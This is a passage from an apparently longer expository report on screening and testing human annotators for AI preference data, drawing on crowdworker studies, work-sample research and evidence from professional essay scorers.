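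The workers first studied the instructions and some examples. They then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, on points such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. The researchers compared the answers with their own. Of the 200 workers, 62 failed an attention check, and only 26 answered all or nearly all of the questions correctly.

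Those 26 could go on to an endurance task, in which they scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the most important information. The task took about an hour, and anyone who finished it passed. Seven people never accepted it and another seven gave up partway, which left 12.

The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new task, which was to compare each of 30 reference summaries with four other summaries and score the overlap in content from 1 to 5, once in each direction. Eight finished within a week, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .534, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Among 276 other workers who had met the same basic requirements but taken neither test, alpha was .080.

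The gap is very large, though the qualification test may not explain all of it. The eight had also received some training and had twice shown that they would finish a long job, while the unscreened workers completed only about two of the 30 sets each. Filtering the unscreened workers afterwards helped less. Keeping only those who had spent enough time and done at least three sets barely changed alpha. A statistical program for identifying competent workers kept 19% of them and raised alpha to .380. A stricter setting raised it to .754 but left only 18 of the 30 sets with any scores.

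To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 of the scoring questions and compared each group's median score with the median from a group of experts. They also tested GPT-4 and workers from CloudResearch, a service that recruits vetted participants.

| Group | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened workers | .534 | .03 | −.61 to .65 |
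| CloudResearch workers | .513 | .08 | −.58 to .67 |
| GPT-4 | – | .83 | .41 to .96 |

The correlation of .03 has an interval that runs from strongly negative to strongly positive, which Zhang and colleagues say is too wide to support any conclusion about the screened workers' accuracy. The study therefore shows that the workers agreed with each other, but not whether they were right.

The published interval is oddly wide. The standard formula gives an interval this wide for about 10 items. For 50 items, it would give roughly −.25 to .31, which would make a strong correlation with the experts unlikely. Either the calculation used far fewer items than the researchers sampled, or the published interval is too wide.

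One sampled item shows how people can agree on a wrong answer. The reference summary was about how rare it is for a chief executive not to speak to the press. The other summary read, in full, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The experts gave a median score of 1, meaning that almost nothing in the second summary also appeared in the first. The screened workers and the CloudResearch workers both gave a median of 5, meaning that everything did.

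The experts could be wrong too. Their alpha of .52 was no better than the screened workers', and members of two groups can agree among themselves to the same degree while the groups give different answers. But GPT-4's high correlation with the experts suggests that their scores were not just noise.

Low agreement can also come from items that give people nothing to judge, and an agreement score based on such items mostly measures luck. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of scores that the same person had given to the same or very similar material. In one of their two datasets, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 on more than half of these pairs. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

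A consistent annotator may still apply a different standard from the one the developer intended. The same researchers note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. If a firm happens to hire only people who take it to mean informative, agreement will rise, but the labels will largely ignore emotional support.

### Accuracy on items with a checkable answer

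Some comparisons have an undisputed answer, such as when one program runs and the other crashes, or when only one response gives the right sum. A firm can put such items in a trial task, or mix them into daily work as gold items, and score each annotator against the known answers.

These items leave out much of the job. Katya's second project was about tone and following instructions, and no calculation can settle whether a reply to someone practicing English is too stiff. Developers also need annotators least for the answers that are easiest to check. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that in mathematics, for example, a developer can create preference data automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. *Multimodal RewardBench* used existing answer keys where possible and paid experts to judge the long, free-form answers that had none. The items that are easiest to score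 may therefore be a poor measure of the work annotators are hired to do.

Checkable items also tend to test coarse distinctions, but Lambert points out that a model can learn from a good choice between two wrong answers. A firm could write items that test such choices, but experts would have to decide which answer was worse, so the measure would again be agreement with experts.

A wrong answer on an undisputed item is clear evidence of a mistake, unlike disagreement with a colleague. These items are therefore most useful for catching people who don't read carefully or lack the knowledge a project needs, and much less useful for ranking competent annotators.

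### Severity, spread and ordering

When annotators score answers instead of choosing between them, a single accuracy figure can hide different kinds of error. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed this for studies of how well people judge other people's personalities. In a simplified form of Cronbach's analysis, the average squared gap between an annotator's scores and the experts' scores is

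(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores that the annotator and the experts give, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores, and r is the correlation between them. The first term measures severity, or how much lower or higher the annotator scores everything. The second measures spread, which is too small if the annotator avoids extreme scores. The third depends mainly on whether the annotator puts the answers in the right order.

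Suppose experts and three annotators score the same four answers out of 10:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average squared error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | – | – |
| Severe annotator | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Annotator who avoids extremes | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6 of 6 |
| Annotator who confuses the order | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 of 6 |

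The severe annotator and the one who mixes up the order have the same average error, so a firm that screened people on that measure would treat them alike. In pairwise comparisons, though, the severe annotator would make no mistakes, while the other would get a third of the pairs wrong.

For pairwise choices, then, only the ordering matters. Reward models have a similar property. Ouyang and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the training loss, because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards.

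Some statistical models of annotation rate each annotator with one number, β, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes as a measure of reliability or expertise. The higher β is, the more closely the annotator's choices follow the underlying order of the rewards. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β multiplies the gap between the two answers' rewards. With a gap of one point, an annotator with a β of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with a β of 0 is guessing. Because β is the same for every topic, it can't reflect that someone may be excellent at judging code and poor at judging medical advice.

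Severity matters again when annotators judge one answer at a time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more inconsistent annotators tended to rate the material as less harmful (a correlation of −.65). Removing lenient annotators can easily flip a majority verdict on whether something is harmful. If annotators were equally lenient about everything, their leniency would not change which of two answers they found worse. But severity also matters if a developer builds comparisons from separate scores by different people, because a mediocre answer scored by a lenient annotator may then beat a good answer scored by a strict one.

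Being strict about one quality and relaxed about another can also affect an annotator's pairwise choices. Someone who is very strict about possible harm but hardly minds an unhelpful answer will often prefer a refusal. How widely an annotator spreads their ratings matters if the developer allows ties or records the strength of each preference, because an annotator who avoids extremes will call more pairs equal.

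### The performance of the reward model

Because the labels are used to train a reward model, the model's performance is a natural criterion for annotation quality, but it is hard to use in practice and there is little research on it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls the link between annotation quality and the final model's performance unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier labels produced worse reward models, but in a simulation without human annotators.

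Someone also has to decide what counts as good performance. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that already have a preferred answer. When people chose those answers, the test again measures agreement with those people.

Working conditions can affect the result as much as the choice of people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a series of reward models, reports an experiment in which the same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also got notes written by a language model on the type of task and what a good answer would need. For the third, they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. The reward model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with the first set, 72.1 with the second and 74.2 with the third.

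The first gain is too small to mean much, because models trained on the three sets before this work had already differed by up to 0.6 points. But the 2.8-point gap between the first and third conditions is substantial, and the people were the same in both. If one data firm gave its annotators better tools than another did, this criterion would make that firm's hiring look better too.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the annotators themselves. They estimated the reliability of each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, without an answer key. They inferred the true preference in each comparison from the votes, estimated how often each annotator matched those inferences, and used the estimates to improve the inferences, repeating these steps until the results settled.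 Most annotators scored between .5 and .8, where random choice among A, B and a tie would give .33. The very low scores mostly belonged to people who had labeled too few items for a stable estimate.

The researchers then trained language models on the inferred preferences, giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. In one test, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, 32 of 36 results improved. But the second dataset did not identify annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the file as a stand-in.

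These results give some support to the idea that some annotators' labels are worth more than others', but they are limited as evidence about accuracy. The method rates annotators as reliable when they match the inferred consensus, so a bias that most annotators share would raise their scores. It also classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and left the ties out of training, so some of the gain may come from dropping unclear comparisons. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the comparisons that annotators had said they were least confident about, the win rate in the same test rose to 45.2%, about half the improvement the method gave. The results also come from three training methods that all work directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

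Even with better studies, reward-model performance would be of little use for judging one annotator. In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues described in the first section, making a quarter of the labels random lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 4 points. If the loss is proportional, one annotator in a team of 40 who labeled entirely at random would lower it by about 0.4 points. That is no larger than the margins of error on OpenAI's reward-model figures, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 points. A firm could hire a whole team under each of two screening procedures and compare the resulting reward models, but it would need one of the other measures to decide which annotators to keep.

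## Trial tasks as work samples

A firm could make a trial task by taking twenty comparisons from last month's project, asking applicants to label them, and hiring the people who get most of them right. Those comparisons may leave out much of the job, and someone has to decide which answers are right.

### From job analysis to test items

The US armed services faced the same problems when they designed hands-on tests for their personnel. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), they did a job analysis, chose a sample of testable tasks, sometimes leaving one out for safety reasons, and turned the sample into test items.

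The job analysis for annotators should cover the kinds of judgment they make and the subjects of the conversations. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a preference dataset that combines choices between two answers, rankings of several answers and scores for single answers, on both neutral and controversial topics. A trial task with only two-way choices on neutral topics would miss much of that work. Other parts of the job won't fit into a short test. Half an hour of labeling can't show how carefully someone works in the fifth hour, and a firm may not be free to show applicants real users' conversations.

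The firm also has to give every applicant the same instructions, time and tools. The National Research Council reports that the armed services learned how hard this was only when they had to give hands-on tests to large numbers of people. *UniSRM* (2026), a paper on a reward model for speech, required annotators to wear headphones and work in a quiet place. For text, tools probably matter more than surroundings. In the Skywork experiment described in the previous section, the same annotators produced more useful data when they had search engines and AI assistants. If annotators may use an assistant on the job, the firm should allow one in the test. If they may not, the firm will struggle to stop applicants from using one when they take the test at home.

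The scoring key is harder to produce. When one answer contains a factual error, the key can be checked against a reference book. Otherwise people have to supply it, and they may not give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested their models. These were personal preferences, and people who follow a written guideline may be more consistent, but one researcher's first impression is still not a good enough key for close pairs.

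Finally, the firm has to check that scorers agree, at least on anything that applicants write. Smith found that few work sample studies report this and that many use a single scorer. Agreement varies with what people are scoring. On a metalworking test, the reliability between scorers was .95 for whether a part met its tolerances and .89 for its finish. When two observers scored how considerate student officers were in a group discussion, the reliability was .54, and it was .23 in a second discussion. Scoring an annotator's explanation of why a reply sounds cold is closer to scoring considerateness than to scoring a metal part.

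Discussion helps scorers agree. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people scored how well a model's answers respected a user's preferences, on a scale of 0 to 2. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from .27 to .72 after they discussed where the boundaries of the scale lay and scored the same items again. Some of the gain may have come from settling those particular items, so a firm should test its scorers on fresh answers after they have talked.

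### An example test

Suppose a firm is hiring for Katya's second project, in which annotators judged a chatbot's replies to people practicing English. It could give applicants 24 comparisons:

| Kind of pair | Comparisons | Example | Source of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | A learner asks for the past tense of "teach", and one reply gives "teached" | A dictionary or similar reference |
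| Difficult | 8 | Both replies correct a learner's email, but the more natural one slightly changes the meaning | Ten experienced annotators, each working alone |
| Policy-dependent | 8 (four pairs, each shown twice) | A learner asks for a one-sentence correction, and one reply adds a second sentence of encouragement | A rule that appears with the pair |

The clear pairs test careful reading and basic English grammar. On the difficult pairs, applicants could earn credit equal to the share of experienced annotators who made the same choice. If seven of ten experienced annotators preferred reply A, choosing A would earn .7 of a point and choosing B would earn .3. An applicant with the same .7 probability of choosing A would average .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58 on such a pair, so the firm should compare applicants with that figure rather than a perfect score.

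A policy-dependent pair has no right answer until the developer supplies a rule. The firm could show each of the four pairs twice, first under the rule that following instructions comes before encouragement, and later in the test under the opposite rule. An applicant who applies the rules will choose the other response the second time, while one who keeps to a personal preference will get exactly half of these comparisons right, however sensible that preference is.

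In the rest of the test, the better reply should be the longer one in half the pairs and the first one in half the pairs. Otherwise an applicant could score well by habitually choosing the longer or first reply. If the first reply were better in 80% of pairs, an applicant who always chose it would score 80% without reading anything. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise against relying on percentage agreement for reasons like this.

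For six of the comparisons, applicants would also explain their choice in a sentence or two. This can reveal someone who picked the right reply only because it was longer. Two scorers would use a checklist to mark whether the applicant had identified the deciding difference between the replies, applied any rule supplied with the pair, and described both replies accurately. Scorers using a checklist record what they see, which leaves less room for general impressions than an overall grade. The firm should keep this score separate from the score for choices and ignore grammar, because a good judge may write clumsily. It could give the explanations more weight on projects like Fowler's, where annotators had to justify every grade.

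### Meta's four tests

Meta published an unusually full account of its annotator tests in *Llama 2* (2023):

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, about 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | 80% agreement with Meta, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
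| Quality judgments | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking several answers to one prompt | More than 26 matches with Meta's team |
| Response writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Only the middle two resemble preference labeling. The language test came first, so an applicant who could judge answers well but wrote poor English might never have reached the ranking questions. Writing responses is a different task from labeling preferences, and because applicants chose their own prompts, they didn't all take the same test.

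These tests make more sense for people who write example answers, which Meta also collected. Chalkidis links the tests to that work and notes that Meta may not have used them for preference annotators. Meta's description is ambiguous because it refers to choosing people for "different data collection tasks".

To pass the third test, candidates had to match the answer key on more than 26 of 31 questions, or at least 87%. That is well above the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other in their summary project. Meta based the key on the judgments of several team members but didn't publish how often they agreed. Unless they agreed much more often than OpenAI's researchers did, they must have chosen fairly clear questions or settled their differences before fixing the key.

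### Ten-item tests and the problem of unanimous keys

In 2023, the researchers who developed instruction backtranslation, a method in which a language model writes prompts to fit existing web pages, also screened crowd workers to compare the finished models' answers. Four of the researchers first judged pairs of answers to 200 prompts. The team then chose ten pairs on which all four agreed, leaving out pairs that were too easy to decide. Crowd workers had to match the researchers on more than 85% of the ten, with "neither" counting as half a match, so they could make one wrong choice or give two "neither" answers. They also had to explain their choices, and the team rejected those whose reasons made no sense. It accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants.

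Requiring unanimity keeps disputed items out of the key, but it also tends to remove the hardest ones. Suppose each of the four researchers independently picks the better answer 95% of the time on an easy pair and 60% of the time on a hard one. All four will agree on .95⁴ + .05⁴, or 81%, of the easy pairs, but on only .60⁴ + .40⁴, or 16%, of the hard ones, so an easy pair is about five times as likely to be kept. Worse, in about one in six of the hard pairs that are kept, all four will have chosen the wrong answer. The team's decision to drop obvious pairs helps reduce the bias toward easy ones. Its ten items could still require careful reading, but they could not test how applicants handled a choice that divided the researchers.

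In 2024, a team comparing language models' verdicts with people's wrote a ten-item test based on its own guidelines. It recruited graduates with a 99% approval rate on the survey site Prolific and accepted the 21 who scored more than 80%. The guidelines illustrated a clear choice with two answers on converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, one of which only told the user to add 32. The real work included less clear choices, such as one between two jokes about programmers, where a guideline is little help in deciding which is funnier.

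Klie and colleagues suggest using examples from the guidelines to check whether applicants have read them, and new items for a more demanding test. Either kind of test can work for people who will evaluate models, as these two groups did, but a firm that wants training labels on difficult answers needs to test applicants on them.

### Trade-offs that applicants have to learn

People who applied to label data for *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model for generated images, first studied the guidelines and worked examples. They then took a test, and the researchers compared the applicants' answers with their own and with those of other annotators. Applicants with low agreement were not hired, but the paper does not give a pass mark.

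The guidelines show why it made sense to teach applicants before testing them. In an early trial, the researchers noticed that their criteria often conflicted, so they wrote rules for the common conflicts. An image that fits the prompt better but is more toxic should usually rank lower. An image that fits the prompt much better and is only slightly worse on realism or harm may rank higher, unless it falls into a sensitive area. Good taste alone would not lead an applicant to exactly these rules. A test on such pairs is therefore fair only if applicants have seen the rules, and then it measures something that annotators have to do. Comparing applicants with other annotators is riskier because of shared biases.

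### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Trial tasks were far from universal in earlier research. Klie and colleagues examined about 300 papers that introduced text datasets with human annotation, mostly published between 2018 and 2022. Only 18% reported a qualification test, and the same share reported training annotators. Some teams may have tested or trained annotators without reporting it.

Recent procedures differ mainly in who supplies the answer key and in how much of the work applicants try. For *HPSv3* (2025), another reward model for images, 20 professional artists labeled a bank of 600 pairs. Each applicant got 20 of these at random and had to match the artists on at least 16. A large bank makes it harder for applicants to share answers, although some will draw easier pairs than others. The artists agreed with one another only as often as the pass mark required, 80% of the time, so a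 typical artist might well have failed. The researchers set no fixed standard for the main task because preferences are subjective, yet they admitted only people who shared the artists' preferences.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) avoided this by not scoring preferences against an answer key. Annotators completed ten multi-turn tasks in the same format as the real work and explained their choice at every turn. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. A group of annotators moved on to the real work only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main phase, the researchers continued to audit explanations and removed people they suspected of using AI to write them. This screen suits projects meant to record different preferences, though it may favor people who are good at explaining themselves.

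Ten-item tests are still in use. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, used a separate one for each subject and required about eight correct answers. Twenty-four of the 33 crowd workers passed. Workers judged whether a science question was sound, or whether a label for a tutor's mistake was correct, so the tests closely sampled the benchmark's work but did not sample choosing between two answers.

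*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, was much more demanding. Applicants needed a master's degree, 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and a Cohen's kappa above .75 on 50 trial items. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of .75 means matching the key 87.5% of the time. Fifty items drawn from all five of the dataset's categories make a better sample than ten. However, the theory test measures knowledge about values, not the ability to label cases.

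Other teams relied on qualifications and later checks. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors with degrees in the subjects of the documents they graded. A separate team could exclude contractors for failed attention checks or low agreement, and it excluded one. *OSReward* (2026), a test set for reward models that judge computer-using agents, used six computer science graduate students, who tried out the software before labeling. Three students independently judged each recording and wrote down their reasoning, and senior researchers resolved disagreements.

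The newer procedures include larger item banks, subject-specific tests and more use of written reasons. But they come from a small group of research projects, several of which built benchmarks rather than training data, so they are weak evidence about what the large developers do now. According to Chalkidis, Meta's later papers contain no information on how the company chose annotators.

### Checking whether the test works

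Neither *Llama 2* nor *ImageReward* reports whether applicants with higher trial scores later produced better labels. A firm could check by comparing trial scores with later accuracy on gold items. But if the same researchers wrote the answer keys for both, the correlation would partly reflect how consistently applicants agree with those researchers.

Smith describes how this happened with older work samples. A 1982 review by Robertson and Kandola found a median validity of .28 for tests of decision-making in described situations. The median was .75 when the criterion was another set of exercises in an assessment center. For tests of manual skill, the median rose from .39 to .49 when the criterion was a similar manual task. Robertson and Kandola warned that correlations like these may measure reliability more than validity. A data firm could reduce the problem by having different experts,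 who haven't seen the trial task, judge a sample of each annotator's real labels.

### Testing before or after training

The US Office of Personnel Management's guide *Work Samples and Simulations* recommends work samples only for skills that applicants should already have. If the employer will teach the work after hiring, the method may not be suitable. Annotation requires both kinds of skill. A firm can expect applicants to read closely and notice a false statement, but it can't expect them to know how a developer weighs harm against helpfulness. Testing untrained applicants on the developer's rules would mostly measure whether they had worked on a similar project. Training also changes the result. Klie and colleagues cite a review of many annotation studies in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement.

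An alternative is the trainability test, in which an instructor teaches the applicant a small part of the job in a standard way and answers questions. The applicant then does the task alone, and the instructor scores the result. Smith reports a 1979 review of 16 studies with 24 correlations, of which 20 were statistically significant and ten were above .50. Most of the correlations were with success in training rather than performance on the job. In a later study of six skilled trades, including bricklaying and welding, the tests predicted training performance in only three.

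The predictions may also weaken over time. In 1975 Siegel and Bergman gave short lessons, each lasting 15 to 30 minutes, to 99 US Navy recruits who had failed the written test for machinist's school. Scores on what they had learned predicted some aspects of their performance nine months later, somewhat better than the Navy's written tests did. At 18 months, however, the written tests predicted nearly every measure and the lesson scores predicted none. Only 54 recruits were available for the first follow-up and 34 for the second, but a larger study in 1983 also found that the lesson scores predicted better at nine months than at 18. This matters little for a six-week labeling contract, but more for a firm that wants to keep annotators and move them between projects.

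For annotators, a trainability test could be a 20-minute lesson on a few of the project's rules, followed by new pairs that depend on them. Choosing rules that are unfamiliar to everyone reduces the advantage of people who have worked for a rival platform. Applicants should get the same lesson and the same number of attempts. *D2VBench* let people practice until they met its standard, which is reasonable for training, but a firm that did this during selection would learn little from the fact that someone eventually passed. It might learn more from how many attempts they needed. When a telephone company gave repairers a short course taken from a six-month one, the time they took to complete it predicted how long they would need for the full course.

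A firm with many applicants could start with the clear and difficult pairs, which a computer can score, and give the lesson only to those who do well. It would then pay for teaching and for scoring written reasons only when they might affect a hiring decision. But the first stage would turn away some people who learn quickly, so the firm should set a modest pass mark for it and do most of the sorting after the lesson.

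## Evidence from professional essay scorers

Researchers have published little on whether people who do well on a trial task later produce better preference labels. Companies that score school and university exams have much better records on a similar question. They hire raters to score students' essays and short answers. Like the annotators on Fowler's projects, raters apply a written standard to other people's texts. Raters must pass a scoring test before they start, and the company then secretly compares some of their scores with experts' scores. Researchers can therefore check whether the test predicted the quality of the work itself, rather than a supervisor's opinion of it.

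### From training to hidden checks

McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes how raters usually qualify to score at ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test that many graduate school applicants take. Raters first study a rubric, which describes what an answer needs for each score. They read answers that experts have scored, learn the reasons for the scores, and practice scoring more answers. Each rater then works alone on a calibration test, a set of answers with known scores. Raters who don't agree with the experts often enough get more training and one more try. Those who fail twice can't score during that shift, and all raters take a calibration test again before the next shift.

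During actual scoring, the company mixes in answers whose scores at least two experts have confirmed independently. ETS calls these validity responses, and they serve the same purpose as gold items in annotation. If possible, they look the same as ordinary answers. An experienced leader also reviews a random sample of each rater's work and discusses mistakes with the rater. In serious cases, the company cancels all of a rater's scores and gives the answers to someone else.

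Experts choose validity responses that clearly deserve a particular score, so these checks leave out borderline answers. Companies therefore also have two raters independently score some ordinary answers, which include borderline ones. But, as with annotators, agreement doesn't prove that either rater is right.

### How well a short test predicts later scoring

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score 75 GRE essays as a calibration test and then another 100 that stood in for the real job. Raters who were more accurate on the test were also more accurate on the later essays. Longer tests were more reliable and predicted later accuracy better, but even a ten-essay test correlated reasonably well with later accuracy and classified raters the same way as the 75-essay test 87% of the time.

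An 87% match between the two tests is equivalent to about six different decisions among 45 raters. How good this match is depends on how many raters pass the long test. If 80% pass, an employer who accepts everyone will match the test's decisions 80% of the time. The 87% figure also measures only agreement between the tests, not how well either predicts later work.

Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule that fails raters who give even one discrepant score, meaning a score far from the correct one. Results under this rule correlated better with later accuracy, but the short tests then classified raters much less accurately. One likely reason is that longer tests give raters more chances to make such an error. A rater who makes one on 2% of essays has an 18% chance of failing a 10-essay test and a 78% chance of failing a 75-essay test. Most people who would fail the long test under this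 rule would therefore pass the short one.

Attali (2019) later argued in *Rater Certification Tests* that the tests raters take before they start work should have fairly low reliability because of how companies use them, and found that they did. Employers still use the results to decide who gets work.

### What 1,329 working raters show

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) used records from real exam scoring instead of an experiment. In spring 2017, about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took a set of English tests. Palermo studied the short written answers, which raters scored 0, 1 or 2. Raters needed a four-year degree, references and a successful interview. After training, they had to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of the answers in one of two ten-answer sets. They automatically failed a set if they gave a 0 where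 the experts gave a 2, or the reverse.

Validity responses made up 5% of the work. They gave Palermo 644,670 scores to compare with the experts', or about 485 per rater. The measure of error was the size of the gap between the two scores, whichever was higher. It averaged 0.16 points, so a typical rater was a point off on roughly one answer in six. Palermo then used a statistical model to divide the variation in these errors by source:

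| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's answer | .031 | 22% |
| The rater | .004 | 3% |
| The exam question | .004 | 3% |
| The rater's team | .001 | 1% |
| Everything else | .100 | 71% |

Some answers were much harder to score than others. "Everything else" includes random mistakes and cases where a particular rater had trouble with a particular answer. Palermo, who works for the testing company Measurement Incorporated, suggests that scoring companies would gain more by improving how they handle difficult answers than by selecting raters more carefully.

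The 3% figure makes the differences between raters seem smaller than they are because it refers to variation in single scores, which depend heavily on luck and on the answer being scored. Over hundreds of answers, luck mostly averages out and differences in raters' general accuracy remain. The standard deviation between raters is the square root of .004, or about .063 points. A rater one standard deviation better than average therefore has an average error of about .10, compared with about .23 for a rater one standard deviation worse. A firm that could tell these two raters apart in advance would cut its average error by more than half by hiring the better one.

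Raters' qualification scores only slightly predicted their accuracy in later work. A rater who had matched the experts on 90% of the qualification answers would have an average later error less than .01 points lower than one who had matched them on 80%. The difference would have been .10 points if the whole advantage had lasted and every error was by one point. Raters who had given a score two points off in one qualification set, but passed another, had later errors about .02 points higher than colleagues with the same overall agreement, or about 12% of the average error. This supports recording serious mistakes, even if failing someone for a single one is too harsh on a short test.

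Palermo could compare only people who had passed, because those who failed to qualify never scored real answers. This range restriction probably makes the test look less useful than it is.

The test was also very short. The variances in the table give a rough estimate of its reliability: variance between raters / (variance between raters + "everything else" / number of answers). This is .004 / (.004 + .010), or about .29, for ten answers and .75 for 75 answers. The estimate for ten answers is probably too low for applicants in general, who differ more than people who have already passed, but it fits Attali's conclusion about reliability. A difference of a few points on a ten-answer test is weak evidence of which of two successful applicants is better.

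### Half an hour of training against months of experience

Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, tested whether people from outside the profession could quickly learn to score essays. The 48 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and needed no qualifications. They scored 20 essays from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score immediately after each one. They earned three points for an exact match and one point for a score off by one, and needed 38 of 60 points to pass. The session took 32 minutes on average and served as both training and test.

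Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them went on to score 100 more essays without feedback. Attali compared their scores with those of 16 raters who had been scoring such essays for at least nine months:

| Median correlation of a rater's scores with | Newly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| The "true" score of the same essay | .77 | .88 |
| The "true" score of the student's other essay | .56 | .58 |
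| The student's score on a verbal test | .53 | .55 |
| The length of the essay | .51 | .61 |

The experienced raters matched the true score more closely, but this comparison favored them because the true score was the average of their own 16 scores. The small differences in the next two rows could easily be due to chance. The newly trained raters' scores were less closely related to essay length. Better essays are often longer, so a lower correlation isn't always an improvement. Still, this result is encouraging for annotation, where annotators may share a preference for long answers.

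Among the 14 newcomers, points earned in training correlated .73 with how well their later scores matched the true scores. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about .33 to .91, but even the low end suggests a useful test. The prediction was probably stronger than in Palermo's data partly because a degree requirement and an interview had not already screened the participants. The test also had twice as many answers as one of Palermo's qualification sets, and its essays were on the same topic as the later work.

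It is less clear how much the trainees learned in half an hour, because the successful ones may already have been good judges of writing when they arrived. Attali could not rule this out but thought the feedback had taught them where the boundaries between scores lay. In a 1961 experiment, 53 untrained readers scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. In Attali's study, the 14 newcomers never gave any one essay more than three different scores, and these were always adjacent on the six-point scale.

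A related patent, *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, covers software that could also record trainees' mouse clicks and how long they spend reading the rubric, and use these records to help decide who qualifies. The experiment gives little reason to select people this way, because neither the time participants first spent reading the materials nor the number of clicks they made in them was related to their success in training. The method might still appeal to data firms that already monitor annotators' computers, as Katya's employer did.

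### Experience, teaching and degrees

Exam boards have traditionally preferred teachers and experienced raters. In Palermo's data, neither group was more accurate than other raters, and raters with graduate degrees did no better than those with only a bachelor's degree. These results would suit a scoring company, since hiring from a larger pool is cheaper, but researchers in Britain have found much the same.

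Meadows and Billington, in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, compared 97 experienced examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. All scored work from GCSE English, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?* studied 57 raters who scored an English test for 14-year-olds. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, though there were small differences on the Shakespeare tasks.

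Some evidence suggests that experience does matter. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new raters and found that their accuracy improved with experience on average, though at different rates. AQA (2019), the exam board that marks about half of the UK's GCSEs and A-levels, lists teaching experience, examining experience and level of education among the characteristics that affect how reliably people score. But experience may improve a person's scoring and still be a poor way to choose between applicants, because a good newcomer can be more accurate than a mediocre veteran.

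The clearest case for education comes from a biology exam. Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, recruited five groups of seven to nine people and trained them to score 23 questions. Each person then scored 50 answers to every question. The researchers measured how often their scores matched those of the principal examiner, the person in charge of scoring the exam:

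| Group | Share of scores matching the principal examiner's |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers new to exam scoring | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People without a degree | 87% |

On 13 questions, raters only had to look for something simple, such as a particular word or letter, and all of them were almost perfectly accurate. Nearly all the differences in accuracy came from the ten questions that required raters to evaluate what the student had written. On those questions, a rater's level of education in any subject predicted accuracy best, followed by education in a relevant subject, then teaching experience, then scoring experience. Suto and Nádas suggest that general academic ability helps people follow scoring instructions and interpret them as the author intended.

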